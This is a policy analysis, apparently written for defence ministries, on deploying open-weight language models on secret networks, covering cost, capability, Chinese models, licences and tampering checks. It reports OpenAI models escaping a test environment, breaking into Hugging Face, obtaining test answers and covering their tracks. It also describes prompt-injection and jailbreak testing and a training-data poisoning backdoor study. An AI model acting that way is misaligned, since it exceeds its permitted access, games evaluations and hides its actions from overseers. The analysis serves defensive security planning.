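| Centurion III | Laptop-sized computer | Not named | Shown at a trade fair in 2026 |
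| Pacific special operations clusters | Small nodes near the troops | Not named | Planned, as of July 2026 |
| CamoGPT | Army network | Not named | Prototype in use |
| GenIAI (France) | Defence ministry's secure network | Mistral preferred; weights open for some of its models | In use, over 100,000 users |
| GenAI.mil | Protected cloud | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok; all closed | In use |

The widely used systems in the table run in data centres, and none is clearly an open-weight deployment. Most of the clearly open-weight systems have only been tested or announced, and access to secret data does not mean a system is used daily. The table lists only public examples, and armed forces have good reasons not to discuss what runs on their secret networks, so it is a poor guide to how many systems exist. It leaves out Ukraine's national model, which is not a military project.

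Patrick McSpadden, a retired Air Force intelligence officer, argued in Stars and Stripes that open models suit disconnected operations because the military can inspect and adapt them. He thinks the most sensitive intelligence, weapons and planning work will still need closed models inside the government's most secure facilities. His claim about disconnected operations fits the record so far. He does not explain why secrecy should favour a closed model, and an open-weight model on the same network keeps queries just as private. Better reasons to use a closed model are its capability and the fact that adversaries cannot download and study it.

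### How much memory a model needs

A chip can run a model at a useful speed only if the weights sit in fast memory. The amount follows from two numbers, how many weights the model has and how many bits the computer uses to store each one:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often train a model with 16 bits per weight and then round the weights to fewer bits. This rounding, called quantisation, saves memory but can reduce accuracy. A model with 20 billion weights needs 40 gigabytes at 16 bits and 10 gigabytes at four bits. A good laptop can hold the 10-gigabyte version and still have room for the text the model is working on.

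Storing the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, takes 1.4 terabytes at four bits per weight, or about 5.6 terabytes at 16. The download is slightly larger than the four-bit figure, at 1.56 terabytes, probably because some weights use more than four bits.

K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its weights are divided into groups and each token passes through only a few of them. K3 uses 16 of its 896 groups at a time, so about 104 billion weights take part in each step. This greatly reduces the computation but not the memory required, because the next token may use any of the other groups.

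Moonshot AI recommends running K3 on 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. The weights would fit on about 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each. The other chips presumably add speed and provide memory for each user's conversation.

The hardware to run Kimi K3 costs more than 17 million yuan, or about $2.4 million at seven yuan to the dollar, according to the Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026) in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*. 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, puts the minimum at 2 million yuan, about $290,000. A system at that price would probably be slow or serve few people.

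A ministry should therefore be careful with reports that someone runs a famous model "on a laptop". When DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, released its R1 model, many people ran "DeepSeek" at home, but mostly small versions with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights. The full R1 has 671 billion. Moonshot has not published a similar set of smaller versions of K3.

### How fast it runs

EdgeRunner measured how fast gpt-oss-20b runs on three machines: an Nvidia RTX 5090 (a top consumer graphics card) and two Apple laptops. A model first reads its input and then writes its answer much more slowly. The last two columns below show how long typical jobs would take, calculated from those speeds. The question comes with supporting documents and takes 10,890 tokens in and 2,625 out. The agent task has about 15 steps and takes about 628,000 tokens in and 22,000 out.

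| Machine | Reads (tokens per second) | Writes (tokens per second) | One question | One agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 | 10,944 | 262 | 11 seconds | 2.3 minutes |
| MacBook Pro M4 Max | 1,659 | 95 | 34 seconds | 10 minutes |
| MacBook Air M3 | 365 | 23 | 2.4 minutes | 45 minutes |

GPT-5 generated 155 tokens per second through OpenAI's service, which was slower than the graphics card and somewhat faster than the better laptop. The comparison favors the local machines because GPT-5 is a far more general model.

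These times are rough. Software that avoids rereading text it has already processed would shorten the agent tasks, while long inputs and a hot laptop on battery power would lengthen them. Even so, the MacBook Air is too slow for heavy use. Running 25 agent tasks a day would take it almost 19 hours, compared with about four for the MacBook Pro and one for the graphics card. It also could not check a data feed once a minute, because each check would take about 90 seconds.

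### What the same work costs in the cloud

FitzGerald and colleagues estimated the cost of one person using GPT-5 through OpenAI's service, at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. They assumed 25 requests a day over 250 working days, or 6,250 requests a year.

- **Answering questions.** The input comes to 6,250 × 10,890, about 68 million tokens, which costs $85. The output comes to 16.4 million tokens and costs $164. The total is $249 a year.
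- **Agent tasks.** The input is 3.9 billion tokens, at $4,904, and the output is 137 million tokens, at $1,369. The total is $6,273.
- **Constant monitoring.** Here the model runs every minute of the year, or 525,600 times, with 10,000 tokens in and 1,500 out. The input costs $6,570 and the output $7,884, for a total of $14,454.

The arithmetic is right, and the token counts for questions come partly from the company's own tests. The weak point is the assumption that a staff officer would give an agent 25 large tasks every working day. Few would, and five a day would cost about $1,250 a year. FitzGerald and colleagues also mention flat-rate subscriptions at $240 and $2,400 a year, which don't charge by the token.

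### When a device pays for itself

Suppose a capable laptop costs $4,000. That is a round figure, and a rugged machine approved for secret military work would cost more. Dividing the price by the yearly cloud bill gives the break-even time. At GPT-5's 2025 prices, that is 16 years for questions, just under eight months for agent tasks and a little over three months for monitoring.

Cloud prices are falling, however. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. On one science exam, the cost of scoring 75% dropped from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. Prices fall fastest just after a level of performance is first reached, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years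 later.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall, of five- to ten-fold a year, and cites earlier estimates ranging from three-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the test.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so by December 2026 prices for models of that quality have had 16 months to fall. The table shows the result of both a five-fold and a 13-fold yearly drop.

| Use | Yearly cost at 2025 prices | Break-even for a $4,000 laptop in 2025 | Yearly cost in December 2026 (five-fold drop) | Yearly cost in December 2026 (13-fold drop) |
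|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | $249 | 16 years | $29 | $8 |
| Agent tasks | $6,273 | 8 months | $734 | $205 |
| Monitoring | $14,454 | 3 months | $1,690 | $473 |

At the December 2026 prices, the laptop would take more than five years to pay for itself on agent tasks with the five-fold price drop, and almost 20 years with the 13-fold drop. On monitoring, it would take between two and nine years. These figures assume that prices stop falling now.

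If prices keep falling, the laptop never pays for itself. When a year's use costs *C* at today's price and the price falls steadily by a factor of *k* each year, all future use costs *C* divided by the natural logarithm of *k*. That is 0.62 × *C* for a five-fold yearly drop and 0.39 × *C* for a 13-fold drop. The most expensive case in the table, monitoring after a five-fold drop, would cost about $1,050 in total, well below the laptop's $4,000.

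Several things weaken this result:

- It holds quality fixed at the level of August 2025. Most people move to better models as they appear, and then their bill falls much more slowly or not at all.
- A device improves too. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A ministry can load next year's model onto this year's laptop without paying for it.
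- Investors may be subsidising cloud prices. Nils Lehr raised this in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, and if he is right, some of the fall could reverse. Roodman and Bye themselves warn that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what people pay.
- The force may need to buy the laptop anyway, in which case only the extra cost of a better one counts.

Sharing a machine matters more than any of these. At 11 seconds a question, one RTX 5090 could answer 25 questions a day for about 100 people in an eight-hour day, if the questions arrived one after another without gaps. If the computer containing it cost $6,000, that would be $60 a person. The computer would have paid for itself in three months at 2025 prices, and would take about two years at the December 2026 price after a five-fold drop. In practice, questions would bunch up and a ministry would need spare capacity for busy mornings,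 although software that processes several requests together would reduce that need somewhat.

For a model as large as K3, whether buying hardware is cheaper than paying for the hosted version depends on the number of users. The hosted version costs $15 per million tokens of output, according to 快刀青衣, who advises small firms to pay for it instead of buying hardware. At that price, about 10,000 people asking 25 questions a day would incur $2.4 million in output charges in a year, roughly the cost of the recommended hardware. A ministry the size of France's might break even quickly if 64 chips could serve that many people, but a small ally would not.

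Savings are a weak argument for putting a model on each soldier's laptop, and EdgeRunner, which sells such models, had reason to present cloud use as expensive. The main reasons to use a laptop are secrecy and the need to work when connections are lost. Secret text cannot go to a commercial cloud service at any price, so the fair comparison for secret work is with a closed model that a vendor installs on the classified network. The price of that model depends on what the ministry can negotiate.

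### The costs the estimate leaves out

EdgeRunner's estimate treats local use as free once the force has bought the hardware. Several costs remain.

The Army's CamoGPT has a team of three service members, four contracted developers and a contracted team lead, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*. Aidan Doyle, a data engineer on the project, said everyone on the team writes code. If each member costs $150,000 a year, an assumed figure, the team costs $1.2 million a year. At EdgeRunner's 2025 estimate of $249 a person, the same money would have bought cloud question-answering for about 4,800 people. The team would cost $12 per user in a force with 100,000 users and $2,400 per user in a force with 500.

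**Security approval.** Before a system handles secret data, security officials have to examine the hardware, the software that runs the model, the access rules and the connections to other systems. Even for controlled unclassified information, EdgeRunner had to build its Army model inside an approved environment. The review takes months of specialists' time, and a ministry that runs its own model has to organise it without a vendor's help. The work grows with the number of connections. The Army's new command platform, NGC2, joins more than 40 applications, and Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes the Army trying to prove it can secure the platform as fast as it fields it. Axios adds that the platform could become one of the military's most attractive hacking targets.

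Electricity for one laptop costs very little. A machine drawing 100 watts for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, uses 200 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $40 at an assumed 20 cents each. The 64 chips for K3 draw nearly 45 kilowatts at full load. Running them at that load all year would use about 394,000 kilowatt-hours and cost about $79,000, not including cooling. A data centre can easily supply 45 kilowatts, but a battalion in the field would need generators and fuel, which is one reason to prefer small models there.

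A ministry's server sits idle most nights, whereas a cloud company keeps its chips busy by pooling requests from many customers. The ministry also needs a second server in case the first fails.

**Updates.** OpenAI can change the filters around ChatGPT the same day somebody finds a way to trick it, but it acknowledges in the gpt-oss model card that it cannot add protections to gpt-oss after release. It also warns that some users will have to build for themselves the safeguards that surround its hosted models. Someone on the ministry's staff has to follow the research on newly found weaknesses and carry new weights and security fixes across to the air-gapped network. That person also has to replace outdated manuals in the document store so that the model doesn't base its answers on them.

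Updating scattered laptops is even slower. A 10-gigabyte model takes about 22 hours to send over a one-megabit-per-second link, so most units would have to wait until they returned to base. Some laptops would run the new version and some the old, and a headquarters comparing their answers would need to know which version each laptop was running.

### The translating ministry's bill

The ministry with documents to translate has an easier problem than a force that needs a model in every vehicle, because its linguists all work on one secret network. Suppose 3,000 reports of about 2,000 tokens each arrive every day, and each translation is as long as the original. At the speeds EdgeRunner measured, a single RTX 5090 running a model with 20 billion weights would translate a day's reports in about six and a half hours. Using GPT-5 for the same volume would have cost about $25,000 a year in 2025,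 if the ministry had been allowed to use it.

By comparison, four engineers at $150,000 each cost $600,000 a year, so staff make up most of the budget whichever model the ministry runs. The ministry gains little by saving on chips and would do better to buy a server with more memory than it needs now, plus a second one as a spare. The extra memory would let the engineers try larger models if a small one handles the adversary's language badly. Eight accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, for instance, hold 640 gigabytes, which is enough for a model with a trillion weights at four bits and some space for the reports, but not enough for K3.

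## Choosing a model by capability, origin and continued supply

The server that the translating ministry was considering has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, enough to hold many open-weight models. The ministry therefore has several to choose from, but the strongest candidates are Chinese, which complicates the choice. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, gives GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples.

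### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Tests from 2026 put the best open-weight models roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Several of these tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and about as capable in cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

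CAISI had tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and found it about eight months behind the leading US models, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reports. CAISI combines the results of many tests into one score, on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model 400 points behind one that solves half the tasks would solve about one in eleven. To estimate a model's lag, CAISI plots the scores of the best US models by release date and finds roughly when they reached that model's score.

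The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in July that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, Hedlin reports. UK AISI used short tasks at four levels of difficulty and longer attacks on simulated networks. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months since 2023, a figure that Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress. Epoch compared Chinese models with American ones rather than open-weight models with closed ones, but the two comparisons have been nearly the same lately.

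These figures are consistent enough that a ministry can probably plan on a lag of about half a year, as long as Chinese developers keep publishing. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, argues that this assumption no longer holds in cybersecurity. It cites an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is within the British range from July, so this is weak evidence that the gap has closed. The more worrying part is that anyone can now download a model this capable.

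### When half a year matters

A lag in months is a poor guide to how much worse the work will be. The best public evidence on the difference in quality comes from a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking skills, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One part used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the top US models. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. The best US models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 achieved it on none.

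The other part was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best US models reached step 28.5. K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven.

Long tasks widen the gap because small differences at each step compound. Suppose a task has 32 equally hard steps and one failure ends the attempt. A model that finishes the task 10% of the time then succeeds at each step about 93% of the time, because 0.93 multiplied by itself 32 times is about 0.1. A model that finishes 65% of the time succeeds at each step about 98.7% of the time. A difference of about six percentage points on one step can therefore become a difference between 10% and 65% on the whole task. This is only an illustration,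 because real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry.

Translating a report is closer to a one-step task than a 32-step one, and staff can read the result. A useful test for such work is whether the best closed model of six months ago would have satisfied the ministry. It very likely would have for translation, summaries and searching manuals, but it may well not have for an agent that plans a supply route through dozens of decisions that depend on one another.

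The lag does the most harm in cyber work, because attackers and defenders compete directly. A defender might ask K3 whether a flaw in a navy's software is dangerous, see it fail to build an attack, and put off the repair, while an attacker with a better model exploits the flaw.

The test also slightly overstates what the closed models can do as products. The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on, so a military whose vendor won't lift them would get less capability than the scores indicate. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so neither K3's one success nor the US models' higher success rate is strong evidence of how they would perform against a well-guarded network.

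K3's results are also becoming outdated. Moonshot AI has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).

### The trouble with Chinese weights

A ministry that runs a Chinese model on an air-gapped network avoids the most familiar objection, that its queries end up in China. It still has to consider how the model itself behaves and how allies will react.

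The evaluations cover model behaviour unevenly. In the July test, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits or attack the simulated network. CAISI called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". An earlier CAISI report, from late 2025, mainly covers the capability of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It found K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

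The clearest figures on security, which are also the oldest, come from September 2025, when CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. To test resistance to prompt injection, CAISI had the models act as agents and planted malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents running US frontier models. In the simulation, agents that followed them sent phishing emails and ran malware. CAISI also made plainly harmful requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's training. The same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of these requests, and the US models complied with 8%.

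The prompt injection result matters more to a military than the 94% result. The 94% mainly concerns what criminals and adversaries can do with the model, since a ministry may want its own copy to refuse less. Prompt injection is a serious risk when translating intercepted messages, because the enemy writes the text that the model reads. But the figures are more than a year old and cover one developer, and the comparison with US frontier models does not show how an American or European open-weight model would perform. A ministry should therefore run the same kind of test on every candidate.

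CAISI also reported that the DeepSeek models repeated false or misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American ones. This could distort a summary of a document about Taiwan but would hardly affect the translation of a maintenance log. CAISI belongs to the department that runs US export controls, so it has some institutional reason to stress Chinese weaknesses, but its joint test with the British produced similar results on capability.

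Hidden behaviour that someone planted in training is a separate worry, and it depends on how well engineers can check the file.

### What the rules allow

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, from its systems. It also bars contractors from using that AI in their work for the department. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell to listed companies. Downloading a free file from Z.ai is legally different from selling to the company, but few procurement officers would want to rely on that distinction.

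A wider ban has not passed. SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies* describes a proposal to keep Chinese AI out of the whole US government, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism.

Opinion inside the military is less uniform than the law might suggest. In April 2026 an official at US Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks enemy ones, would not rule out using foreign models. Lagging does the most harm in cyber work, where the best open-weight models are Chinese, so a cyber command has more reason than most to keep the option. It also has reason to study the models its opponents can download, even if it never relies on them.

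American law does not bind allies, but American objections to Chinese models might still limit their choices. The House committees compare these models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small US carriers kept buying after a warning in 2012 because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees also want the United States to work with allies on AI rules. An ally that puts a Chinese model on the network where it stores American intelligence reports should expect questions from Washington and might receive fewer reports. For most ministries, this risk is probably a stronger reason to avoid Chinese weights than any measured flaw in them.

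A ministry can also acquire a Chinese model by accident. Anyone may adapt and rename a downloaded model, and the House committees warn that it can end up unlabeled in other products. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built its Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. A ministry that buys a finished system therefore has to ask the contractor in writing which base model the system uses.

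There is also a dispute about how Chinese developers made their models so capable. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA accused six of them, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models for distillation, which means training one model on another's output. In a joint letter in July, more than 25 technology companies had already argued that distillation is common practice and that the law should deal with actual theft separately. The accusation is not evidence of how well the resulting models translate, but it makes a Chinese base model harder to defend in an allied parliament.

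### American and European models, and their licences

The House committees concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones at the price and performance companies want. A ministry that rules out Chinese models therefore gives up some capability on top of the half-year lag, though none of the evaluations above measures how much.

What the remaining developers allow varies more than one might expect:

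| Model | Developer | Licence | Main consequence for a ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | OpenAI, US | Apache 2.0 | Military use needs no permission |
| Llama 4 | Meta, US | Meta's own | Military use only for the governments Meta has approved |
| Gemma 3 | Google, US | Google's own | Google reserves the right to restrict uses that break its policy |
| Nemotron | Nvidia, US | Nvidia's own (2025 version) | Rights end if the user removes guardrails without suitable replacements |
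| OLMo | Ai2, a US non-profit | Apache 2.0 | Training data published too |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral, France | Apache 2.0 | Military use needs no permission; Mistral keeps some other models closed |
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | Apache 2.0 | Training data published too |

Developers change their terms between versions, so the licence that counts is the one attached to the file the ministry downloads.

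A developer's licence can limit which militaries and contractors use its models, as Meta's has. Meta lifted its military ban for US agencies in November 2024 and soon did the same for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and the institutions of NATO and the European Union. Poland and the Netherlands are in NATO but are not named, so their defence ministries would have to ask Meta for permission. The Llama 4 policy also denies companies based in the EU a licence for models that process images, which all Llama 4 models do, so a contractor based there could not safely build on one.

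DeepSeek published its R1 model under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, including military work, so on paper a European army has clearer rights to this Chinese model than to Meta's models.

Nvidia's clause poses a different risk. A ministry that trains away a model's refusals so that it will translate an explosives manual has arguably removed a guardrail, and would need to show that it had replaced it with a suitable one.

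OLMo and Apertus come closest to providing the full technical data that CSIS wants for military equipment, because a contractor could in principle rebuild them. Both are small by current standards, so a ministry would have to check whether they handle its languages well enough.

### Whether there will be a next version

A ministry keeps its downloaded copy of a model whatever governments later decide, but the developer may not publish a successor. If a ministry adopts an open-weight model that is six months behind the frontier in December 2026, and no better open model follows, its model will be 18 months behind by December 2027. That lag is acceptable for a while in a translation system, but not in a cyber unit.

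In July 2026, China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, with options as far-reaching as barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls covering 23 AI technologies (Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). In "A Closing Door on Open Weights?", CNAS interpreted the draft as a possible turn away from China's long-standing support for open release.

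The draft is milder than that title suggests. It restricts exports of models with more than two trillion weights, but exempts those already published, and future open releases would get an automatic licence (Caixin, *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术*, 2026). The ministry told the state news agency Xinhua that approval would be granted more or less on filing (谢 and 黄, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 2026). In the weeks after the draft appeared, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily calls the largest open model in the world. It must be well over the threshold, since K3 already was.

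Even with automatic licences, requiring developers to file before each large release would let officials delay or refuse one without passing a new law. The draft also counts installing a restricted model on a customer's premises abroad as an export, but not selling access over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign ministry that pays a Chinese firm to install such a model on its own network would therefore depend on Beijing's approval, while one that downloads a published file would not.

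Export restrictions are most likely to target cyber skills. The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict technology for finding software flaws. Developers are already cautious about releasing models with these skills. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Supply is therefore least certain for the open models that a cyber command would most want.

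China also has reasons to keep releasing open-weight models. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, and that open release partly offsets American chip controls by letting developers elsewhere improve Chinese models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes a wide range of Chinese developers, so the supply would not end if one firm stopped releasing its models. An order from Beijing could still affect all of them at once. The firms also want revenue, and the House committees say that the "monetization phase has begun", pointing to new licences that set conditions for large commercial users, as Kimi K3's does.

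The debate in Washington has mostly been about the use of open-weight models. In July 2026, reports said that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese ones. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell, IBM, the model-sharing site Hugging Face and more than 20 other companies signed the July letter against banning open weights, and that OpenAI joined days later. Many signatories have a commercial stake in the outcome because they sell chips or computers that run open models, or publish such models themselves.

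Anthropic publishes no open-weight frontier models and might have gained from a ban on US firms using Chinese weights, but its chief executive also opposed one. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei's main fear is that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than America's, which the ban would do nothing to address. His wording leaves open what should happen to models that do have dangerous capabilities. If US policy adopts that distinction, it could restrict American releases as well as Chinese ones, and the most capable American open-weight models would be the first to stop appearing.

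It is unclear how a ban would work. Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could enforce one and what it would mean for countries that want control of their own systems. For an ally, the effects would probably be indirect. Hugging Face, where many people download open models, has much of its business in the United States and might have to remove some files. An American contractor might have to stop supporting a system that contains a Chinese model. A ministry can cheaply protect itself against the removal of files by keeping its own copies of several models, the software that runs them and the text of each licence.

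### The translating ministry's shortlist

Suppose the ministry belongs to an EU country that Meta has not approved by name. Its engineers start with six candidates: Kimi K3, gpt-oss-120b, a mid-sized model from Alibaba's Qwen family, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 and Mistral Large 3.

K3 is too big for the server. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion weights and needs about 340 gigabytes at four bits per weight, so it fits and leaves room for the reports.

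The engineers then test the other five on unclassified texts in the three languages, such as press reports and old military manuals, and compare the results with reference translations by the ministry's linguists. Suppose gpt-oss-120b does well in English but garbles place names and unit abbreviations in the adversary's language. This would not be surprising, since OpenAI trained it mostly on English text. The engineers reject it, even though its licence is ideal.

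Even if Qwen scores best, the ministry rejects it because of its origin and accepts a somewhat worse translation. Its engineers could isolate the model and test it heavily, and they might well find nothing wrong. But the ministry's English reports come from allies, some of whom would object to Qwen, and losing those reports would do more harm than the worse translation. If Qwen were the only model that could handle the adversary's language at all, the decision would be harder, and the ministry might use it only for captured papers, on a separate machine that never holds allied material.

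Llama 4 Maverick's licence rules it out. The ministry could ask Meta for permission, but its contractor is an EU company, and the licence terms exclude EU companies.

That leaves Gemma 3 and Mistral Large 3, and the ministry has to guess which developer is more likely to keep publishing. Google has more money and a longer record of regular releases, but the US government cut off foreigners' access to two American models in June and could restrict open releases too. Mistral is smaller and already keeps some of its models closed, but it answers to an EU government, and the French armed forces prefer its models. An EU ministry would probably choose Mistral Large 3 and keep Gemma 3 in reserve, while a ministry in Asia might sensibly do the reverse.

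The engineers keep Gemma installed and run the same test texts through it whenever they retune the main model, so that they know what they would lose by switching. They also test each new release from Google and Mistral. If Mistral stops publishing weights, the ministry will still have its copy, its paired translations and a recently tested second model.

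## Checking downloaded weights for tampering

The translating ministry has chosen Mistral Large 3, with Gemma 3 in reserve, and its engineers must decide whether the files are safe to move onto the secret network. As advocates of open weights stress, holding the weights allows checks that are impossible with a closed service. However, no method known in late 2026 can show that a large model is free of hidden behaviour, and the most dependable checks cover the file and its software, not what the model has learned.

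### What inspection means for a model

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) compared 258 papers on research that needed a model's weights with 137 on research that used closed models. Researchers using closed models did little more than send prompts and study the answers, while those with the weights could also retrain models, alter them and inspect their internals.

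A ministry can use the same freedom to look for tampering. It can run as many tests as its hardware allows without revealing to a vendor which subjects worry it. Its engineers can record the model's internal activity, meaning the numbers that pass between layers as the model processes a text, and look for patterns that accompany bad output. They can also subtract one version's weights from another's to see which ones a contractor changed. Because the file stays the same, a test result still holds months later. Developers of closed models withdraw old versions, which makes earlier findings impossible to repeat, as Miller and colleagues point out.

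Inspecting weights is still very different from reading source code, where a programmer can follow the rules. Mistral Large 3's 675 billion weights contain no line such as "if the message contains this phrase, leave out the second paragraph". Training would spread such a rule over many weights that also affect other behavior. Without the training data, the ministry usually can't look for the rule's origin either.

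### Source and checksum

A checksum is a short string that software computes from a file, and changing even one weight changes the string. The engineers compute it for their download and compare it with the one the developer published. If the two match, the files are almost certainly identical. A match doesn't show that the model behaves well, and Tanveer (2026) adds in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that the comparison is only as reliable as the source of the published checksum. Someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the checksum beside it. The ministry should therefore get the checksum by another route, such as by asking Mistral directly.

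Events in 2026 showed that the sites and firms that handle open models are targets. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site citing TechCrunch, reports that the models had obtained answers to cybersecurity tests and were apparently covering their tracks. Neither account mentions altered model files, but an intruder with enough access could have replaced one.

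In October another attack targeted the access keys of people who use OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. In November Fireworks, which runs and trains open models for developers, announced that intruders had reached some customers' weights, datasets and payment details. The Fireworks case matters most to a ministry that hires a contractor, because the ministry's tuned weights would be on the contractor's machines. A checksum would show whether an intruder had changed the weights but could not undo a theft. Hugging Face has since begun replacing its administrators' access keys far more often and has tightened its network security, InternetUA reports. Hugging Face would prefer not to restrict who may upload models.

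A checksum cannot detect behaviour that was already in the model when the developer published it. It also does not help if the ministry downloads a different file from the one the developer vouched for, which is easy to do by accident. Mistral Large 3 fits on the ministry's server only if its weights are rounded to about four bits each, and many of the rounded copies online come from volunteers. The engineers should download the developer's original and round it themselves. They can then record a checksum of their version and use it to check every later copy.

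### File format and loading software

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates two kinds of tampering. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model's files that runs when the model is loaded, or can train hidden behaviour into the weights. Security staff already know how to deal with the first kind. Some older file formats can contain program instructions, while newer ones such as safetensors hold only numbers and labels, so the ministry can refuse the older formats. Some models also come with their own program files, which an engineer has to read before running. Malware scanners catch known malicious code but may miss new malicious code.

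The software that runs the model is probably an easier target than the weights. It includes chip drivers and dozens of libraries, many of them written by volunteers. Tanveer recalls the 2024 case of xz-utils, a widely used compression tool. An attacker spent about two years winning its maintainers' trust before planting a backdoor, which was discovered because logins were unusually slow. A ministry can reduce this risk by keeping its own copies of each library, and by first loading the model on an isolated spare machine and watching for attempts to open other files or make connections. But it then has to review every security update before installing it, which leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

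An air gap stops malicious code from reporting to its author, but the code could still delete files or corrupt translations.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

Even if Mistral's staff are honest and the file is intact, the model could contain a backdoor, because developers train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch to test how much poisoned text an attacker would need (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to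 produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

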